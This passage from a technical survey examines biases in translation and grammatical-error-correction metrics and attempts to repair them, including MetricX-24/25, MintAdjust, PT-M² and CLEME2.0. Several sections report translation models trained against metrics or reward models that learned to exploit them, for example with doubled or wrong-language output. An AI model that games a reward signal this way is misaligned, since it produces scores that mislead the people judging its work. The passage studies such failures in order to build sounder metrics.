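Part of the disagreement on SEEDA has nothing to do with weights, as ERRANT's large gain under TrueSkill showed. Goto and colleagues applied the human ranking procedure to the metrics in three steps:

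1. Score every system's correction of a sentence with the metric.
2. For each pair of systems, record a win for the one with the higher score, or a tie.
3. Feed all the results into TrueSkill and rank the systems by its output.

For most metrics, this improved agreement with the human rankings. At WMT25, though, the human scores and AutoRank's metric scores were both plain averages over segments, so a mismatch in procedure can't explain the disagreements there.

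Counting wins can also hide a wrong weight. The metric from the worked model gives a grammar fix 1 point and an orthographic fix 0.05, while raters give them 1 and 0.5. Suppose systems A and B correct the same ten sentences. In eight, the only difference is that A fixes a capital letter that B misses, and in the other two, B fixes a verb that A misses. The metric and the raters both prefer A in eight sentences and B in two, so the win counts match even though the weights differ.

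| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Total credit from the metric | 0.4 | 2 |
| Total value to raters | 4 | 2 |
| Sentences won, by the metric | 8 | 2 |
| Sentences won, by the raters | 8 | 2 |

Averaging the metric's scores ranks B first, contrary to the raters' judgment. Counting the sentences each system wins ranks A first, because even a tiny credit for a capital letter decides a sentence when nothing else differs. Counting wins fails when the two kinds of fix compete within a sentence. If A fixes three capitals and B fixes one verb, raters prefer A by 1.5 to 1, but the metric scores B higher, by 1 to 0.15. Counting wins can also magnify a small bias. If a metric adds 0.001 for a familiar style, a system's average would hardly change, but that system could win every sentence on which the corrections are otherwise equal.

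## Attempts to correct a metric's weights

Counting wins changes how a ranking uses a metric's scores but leaves the metric's weights unchanged. Researchers have also tried to correct the weights by retraining the metric on errors it misjudges, adjusting its scores for systems tuned on it, or giving every edit an explicit weight. All of these repairs fix only biases that someone has already noticed, and optimising a system against the repaired metric may expose others.

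### Adding bad translations to the training data

In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) addressed failures that were too rare in MetricX's training data for it to learn to recognise. They made artificial translations from WMT data in 49 language pairs and assigned each an MQM penalty between 0 (perfect) and 25. In the final training stage, they used only one artificial example of each kind for every 5,000 ordinary ones.

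For the test, they paired each artificial translation with an intact one and calculated the percentage of pairs in which the metric preferred the correct translation. The table shows this percentage before and after they added the artificial examples.

| Artificial translation | Assigned penalty | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 25 | 53.6 → 97.3 | 66.1 → 93.7 |
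| Random words in the target language | 25 | 99.7 → 99.7 | 99.6 → 99.9 |
| Fluent text that translates a different source | 25 | 92.1 → 98.7 | 95.3 → 99.4 |
| Translation with a sentence or 20–80% of its words missing | 5–25 | 82.3 → 96.3 | 93.5 → 97.3 |
| Translation written twice | 25 | 99.6 → 99.4 | 97.9 → 98.1 |
| Reference without its final punctuation mark | 1 | 85.6 → 82.4 | 73.9 → 69.3 |
| The reference itself | 0 | 72.9 → 75.1 | 62.6 → 64.1 |

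The repair worked well for empty and incomplete translations. Juraska and colleagues left examples of doubled translations out of the training because the model had already learned to recognise them from human ratings. They had added direct assessment scores to the final stage to preserve the metric's accuracy in more languages. When the metric had a reference translation, this addition alone raised accuracy on doubled translations from 87.6% to 99.6%, and on incomplete ones from 68.8% to 82.3%. This partly answers the objection, since more varied human ratings corrected weaknesses they hadn't been added to correct.

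The metric became slightly worse at handling missing punctuation. Juraska and colleagues suspect the assigned penalties, which were set as if every reference were perfect. If a reference has faults that deserve a penalty of 3, it deserves about 4 without its full stop, but the training label is 1, so the model learns to be more lenient. An error of 3 hardly matters when the right penalty is 25, but it can outweigh a penalty of 1. Training a metric to give weight to capital letters would raise the same problem. When Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET, they avoided it by subtracting a penalty from the altered translation's own human score.

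The artificial examples had little effect on agreement with human raters. When the metric used a reference, agreement on single segments changed by less than one percentage point in each language pair, and agreement at the system level stayed the same or rose slightly. Without a reference, the largest fall at the system level was about two points. Each version was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. It is also unsurprising that agreement did not fall much, because the ordinary systems in such a test seldom leave a translation empty or half finished.

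Optimising models against MetricX has since exposed failures that the repair did not prevent. In the training by Liu and colleagues, MetricX scored doubled translations too highly because the second copy passed for a reference. MetricX recognised doubled translations almost perfectly in the test above, but the copy there simply followed the first translation after a space. The artificial examples also included no translations in the wrong language, the other flaw that Liu and colleagues' models exploited. The drifting translations in the CoDrift challenge set fall into a gap between two of the repaired failures, incomplete text and unrelated text.

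For MetricX-25, Juraska and colleagues kept a small share of the artificial examples in both training stages. They replaced the underlying language model with Gemma 3 and added labels for the source and target languages, including the country for languages such as Arabic. These labels give the metric information it would need to detect a translation in the wrong language or dialect, but it may not use them, since it would learn little from the labels unless the training data also include such translations.

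They also stopped capping penalties at 25, because long documents can contain more errors than that. The artificial examples still have a maximum of 25, which suits single sentences but would be too lenient for a long document entirely unrelated to its source. When given a reference translation, MetricX-25 agreed with raters on single segments more often than MetricX-24 did (for example, 57.7% compared with 53.9% for Japanese–Chinese). At the system level, agreement rose for that pair but fell for English–German and English–Spanish.

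A similar change to the training data in grammatical error correction did make the metric worse in one respect. Ryu and colleagues trained versions of SURE with and without free rewrites among the corrections it learned to compare. Including the rewrites raised its correlation with SEEDA's sentence-based system rankings from 0.962 to 0.989 when the fluent human corrections were included, but lowered its accuracy on single pairs in the edit-based data from 80.2% to 78.5%.

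### Adjusting the scores of optimised systems

Another approach corrects a metric's scores without changing the metric. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal and colleagues first used two experiments to measure how much metrics favour systems tuned on them.

In the first experiment, Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, was trained separately on four sets of 80,000 sentence pairs drawn from a pool of 10 million. One set was random, and the other three contained the pairs that scored highest on the QE metrics CometKiwi, MetricX and xCOMET, respectively. For English–Chinese, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the pairs that metric had scored highest.

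Pombal and colleagues' tables don't support their claim that the other language pairs lead to similar conclusions. For German–English and Chinese–English, all nine metrics, including MetricX and xCOMET, gave the better score to the model trained on the data CometKiwi selected. For English–German, eight of the nine did. CometKiwi may have selected better data, so the experiment is weak evidence that metrics are biased towards models trained on data they selected.

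The second experiment, on MBR decoding, gave clearer results. A 7-billion-parameter translation model, Tower-v2, produced 20 candidates per sentence, and a metric selected one. These are the English–Chinese scores, where lower is better for MetricX:

| Translations chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
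| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

The COMET score improved for COMET's selections and declined slightly for BLEURT's, while the BLEURT score did the reverse. In the other three language pairs, both scores improved for both sets of selections.

Two LLM judges showed the same self-preference for Chinese–English. Choosing translations with Prometheus 2 raised the average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.6 to 80.8. InstructScore, the other judge, also rated its own selections higher than greedy output, but COMET again did not. Both judges are older and fairly small, so the result may not hold for the much stronger judges of 2026.

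Pombal and colleagues also checked COMET against human scores from WMT24. They compared the English–Chinese translations of Tower-v2, which had used COMET for MBR decoding, with those of four systems that had not used COMET. They did the same for GPT-4, which raters had ranked best. For a given difference in human scores, Tower-v2 had a larger advantage in COMET scores than GPT-4 did.

Their correction, called MintAdjust, replaces COMET's scores with predictions made from other metrics:

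1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET, such as Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
2. Score each translation with COMET, chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (1,000 here), to predict the COMET score from the other four.
4. For the systems being ranked, calculate the other four scores and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

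If COMET gives a translation 90 but usually gives 86 to ordinary translations with the same scores on the other four metrics, the adjusted score is about 86. The method doesn't require human ratings or knowing which kinds of error COMET underweights, so it can correct unknown biases, as long as the other metrics don't share them.

Pombal and colleagues tested it on 11 language pairs from WMT24, using only comparisons that involved Tower-v2. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, is high when the metric and the raters rank the same system higher with similar statistical confidence. The right-hand column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

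| Ranking based on | All comparisons | Strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| AutoRank, using the other four metrics | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| Average of the four metrics, scaled by segment | 0.819 | 0.676 |
| COMET, adjusted | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Over all comparisons, the correction improved on plain COMET by only 0.0001. It helped in seven language pairs, mostly by small amounts, but a drop from 0.814 to 0.715 for English–Ukrainian cancelled out the gains. Among the strongest systems, more than half of the small average improvement came from Japanese–Chinese.

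Other versions did better. One that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems' translations reached 0.866, compared with 0.846 for averaging the same metrics by segment. But that version was the best of 18 tried on the same data, so its advantage would probably shrink on new data.

Because the random forest is trained to imitate COMET, it relies most on the metrics that behave most like COMET, which are also the most likely to share its biases. At WMT25, for example, XCOMET, CometKiwi and MetricX all overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations into Egyptian Arabic, so predicting the XCOMET score from the other two would have left most of the error in place.

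### Giving edits explicit weights

In grammatical error correction, some metrics calculate a weight for each edit and use it in an ordinary formula. Anyone can inspect these weights without inferring them from whole-sentence scores.

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation and Beyond*, began with a failed attempt to use BERTScore directly. Most words in a correction are the same as in the source, so they dominated the score, and its correlation with human rankings of the 2014 systems was only 0.262. PT-M², their alternative, uses BERTScore only to weight edits. Let $S_e$ be the source with edit $e$ alone applied. The weight is

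$$w_e = \big|\text{BERTScore}(S_e,\text{ref}) - \text{BERTScore}(S,\text{ref})\big|$$

Precision and recall then add up weights instead of counting edits. With $E$ for the system's edits and $G$ for the reference's,

$$P = \frac{\sum_{e \in E \cap G} w_e}{\sum_{e \in E} w_e} \qquad R = \frac{\sum_{e \in E \cap G} w_e}{\sum_{e \in G} w_e}$$

and the two combine into $F_{0.5}$ as usual. Taking the absolute value means that a harmful edit with a large effect lowers precision a lot.

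In one example, the reference changes [entire → entirely] and [skill → skills]. One system makes both changes but also wrongly deletes *the*. A second system corrects only *skill*. M², which counts edits equally, scores the second system higher, 0.83 to 0.71, while PT-M² scores the first higher, 0.88 to 0.44, and the raters also preferred the first. These scores imply that PT-M² gives [entire → entirely] about six times the weight of [skill → skills].

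On the 2014 systems, the weights raised the correlation of sentence-level M² from 0.871 to 0.949. When Gong and colleagues inverted the weights, so that minor edits counted most, the correlation fell well below that of unweighted M². The weights therefore contain useful information about which edits matter.

*CLEME2.0* also gives weights to groups of edits. It calculates four shares:

- **Hit:** errors in the reference that the system corrected properly.
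- **Wrong:** errors that it changed but did not correct properly.
- **Under:** errors that it left alone.
- **Over:** the system's edits in places where the reference makes no change, as a share of all its edits.

The corpus-level score is

$$0.45\,\text{Hit} + 0.35\,(1-\text{Wrong}) + 0.15\,(1-\text{Under}) + 0.05\,(1-\text{Over})$$

The first three shares always add up to 1, so this simplifies to

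$$0.40 + 0.60\,\text{Hit} - 0.20\,\text{Wrong} - 0.05\,\text{Over}$$

Individual edits can count equally within each group or have weights like those in PT-M². The paper also tried asking the language model Llama 2 to rate each edit's importance from 1 to 5, which worked less well. These are the paper's Pearson correlations with the SEEDA rankings of newer systems:

| Metric | Edit-based ranking | Sentence-based ranking |
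|---|---|---|
| M² | 0.791 | 0.658 |
| PT-M² | 0.896 | 0.845 |
| ERRANT | 0.697 | 0.557 |
| PT-ERRANT | 0.888 | 0.818 |
| CLEME, the earlier version | 0.755 | 0.633 |
| CLEME2.0, equal edit weights | 0.945 | 0.937 |
| CLEME2.0, similarity weights | 0.948 | 0.923 |

Weighting single edits helped M² and ERRANT considerably. In CLEME2.0, most of the gain came from the groups and their weights. Weighting the single edits as well hardly changed these correlations, but it raised the rank correlation with the sentence-based ranking from 0.865 to 0.914.

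The absolute figures are uncertain. When Ryu and colleagues reran the metrics on the edit-based ranking, CLEME2.0 reached only 0.643, PT-ERRANT 0.588 and ERRANT 0.386. SOME, which uses no references, scored 0.901 in both papers, so the discrepancy probably comes from a difference in the references or in how the reference-based metrics were run. The benefit of weighting was more stable, with PT-ERRANT beating ERRANT by about 0.2 in both papers. But when Ryu and colleagues added the fluent rewrites, PT-ERRANT's correlation fell to −0.536, so its weights did not solve ERRANT's problem with free rewriting.

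CLEME2.0 handles such rewriting better because it barely penalises unnecessary edits. In the earlier example, replacing one unmatched edit with seven changes of style lowered ERRANT's score from 0.68 to 0.33. If all the unmatched edits are in places the reference doesn't change, CLEME2.0's score with equal edit weights only falls from 0.69 to 0.67. It would fall by the same amount if the seven edits changed the writer's meaning. Any number of unnecessary edits can lower a system's score by at most 0.05 at the corpus level, or 0.20 with the weights used for sentence scores. Training a system on this metric would therefore do little to discourage them.

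Explicit weights don't necessarily give orthographic edits more credit either. ERRANT gives a capitalization edit the same weight as a verb edit, but weights based on a language model can again give orthographic edits low credit, as SOME and IMPARA do. *CLEME2.0* justifies unequal weights partly on the grounds that punctuation often matters less than content words.

The same could happen in UOT-ERRANT, which Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) propose in *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation*. The metric removes each edit from the finished correction and weights the edit by how far the sentence's vector moves. Similar edits can match even if their wording differs. Edits to content words tend to get larger weights. The vectors come from the language model ELECTRA, whose standard English version converts text to lower case. If the metric uses that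 version, an edit that only changes capitalization has a weight of zero.

This kind of bias is at least easy to find and fix. A developer could list the average weight of each error type and raise the weight for orthographic edits by hand.

### Testing new metrics under optimisation

A few papers from 2026 train a system on a metric and examine the result, which is the most direct way to find out whether the metric has other exploitable biases.

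*GRRM* (2026) trained translation models on several reward models. One of them, PQM-GenRM, caused severe failures, with scores for translation out of English dropping as low as 7.13. The failures occurred whether or not the models reasoned before translating, so the paper attributes them to the reward model rather than the kind of system trained on it. Its own reward model, GRRM, avoided this collapse and did better than BLEURT on most benchmarks. The paper's evaluation relies on BLEURT-20 and an LLM judge, which can reveal a collapse but might miss a gradual drift towards errors they also underweight.

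*When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) reports a similar test with CuRIL, a judge for translations of social media posts. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with CuRIL as the reward, and two other LLM judges, GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the trained model above versions without this training. Using separate judges is a sensible precaution, but their agreement is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

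*PEAR* (2026) presents a QE metric that compares two translations directly and predicts how much better one is. Its scores correlate less than usual with those of other leading metrics, at about 0.71 with MetricX for English–German and 0.26 for Japanese–Chinese. If its biases also differ, it would be useful in an ensemble. The paper suggests this could reduce over-optimisation but leaves the question to future work.

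In a test of MBR decoding, translations chosen by PEAR scored better on XCOMET, CometKiwi and MetricX than those chosen by COMET or BLEURT. But PEAR and the three scoring metrics were all trained on WMT ratings, so shared bias could have contributed to the result. PEAR's training data also contained no artificial examples of known failures.

In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge compare two translations separately for faithfulness, fluency and style before reaching an overall verdict. They used this metric to rank six systems, including ALMA-13B-R, whose developers had trained it to prefer translations that automatic metrics scored highly. ALMA-13B-R ranked at the top on CometKiwi but second to last on FiRE's faithfulness comparison. Separate scores can thus expose a loss of accuracy that a single score hides. However, Gao, Yang and colleagues did not train a system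 on FiRE, and such a system could still learn to exploit the judge.
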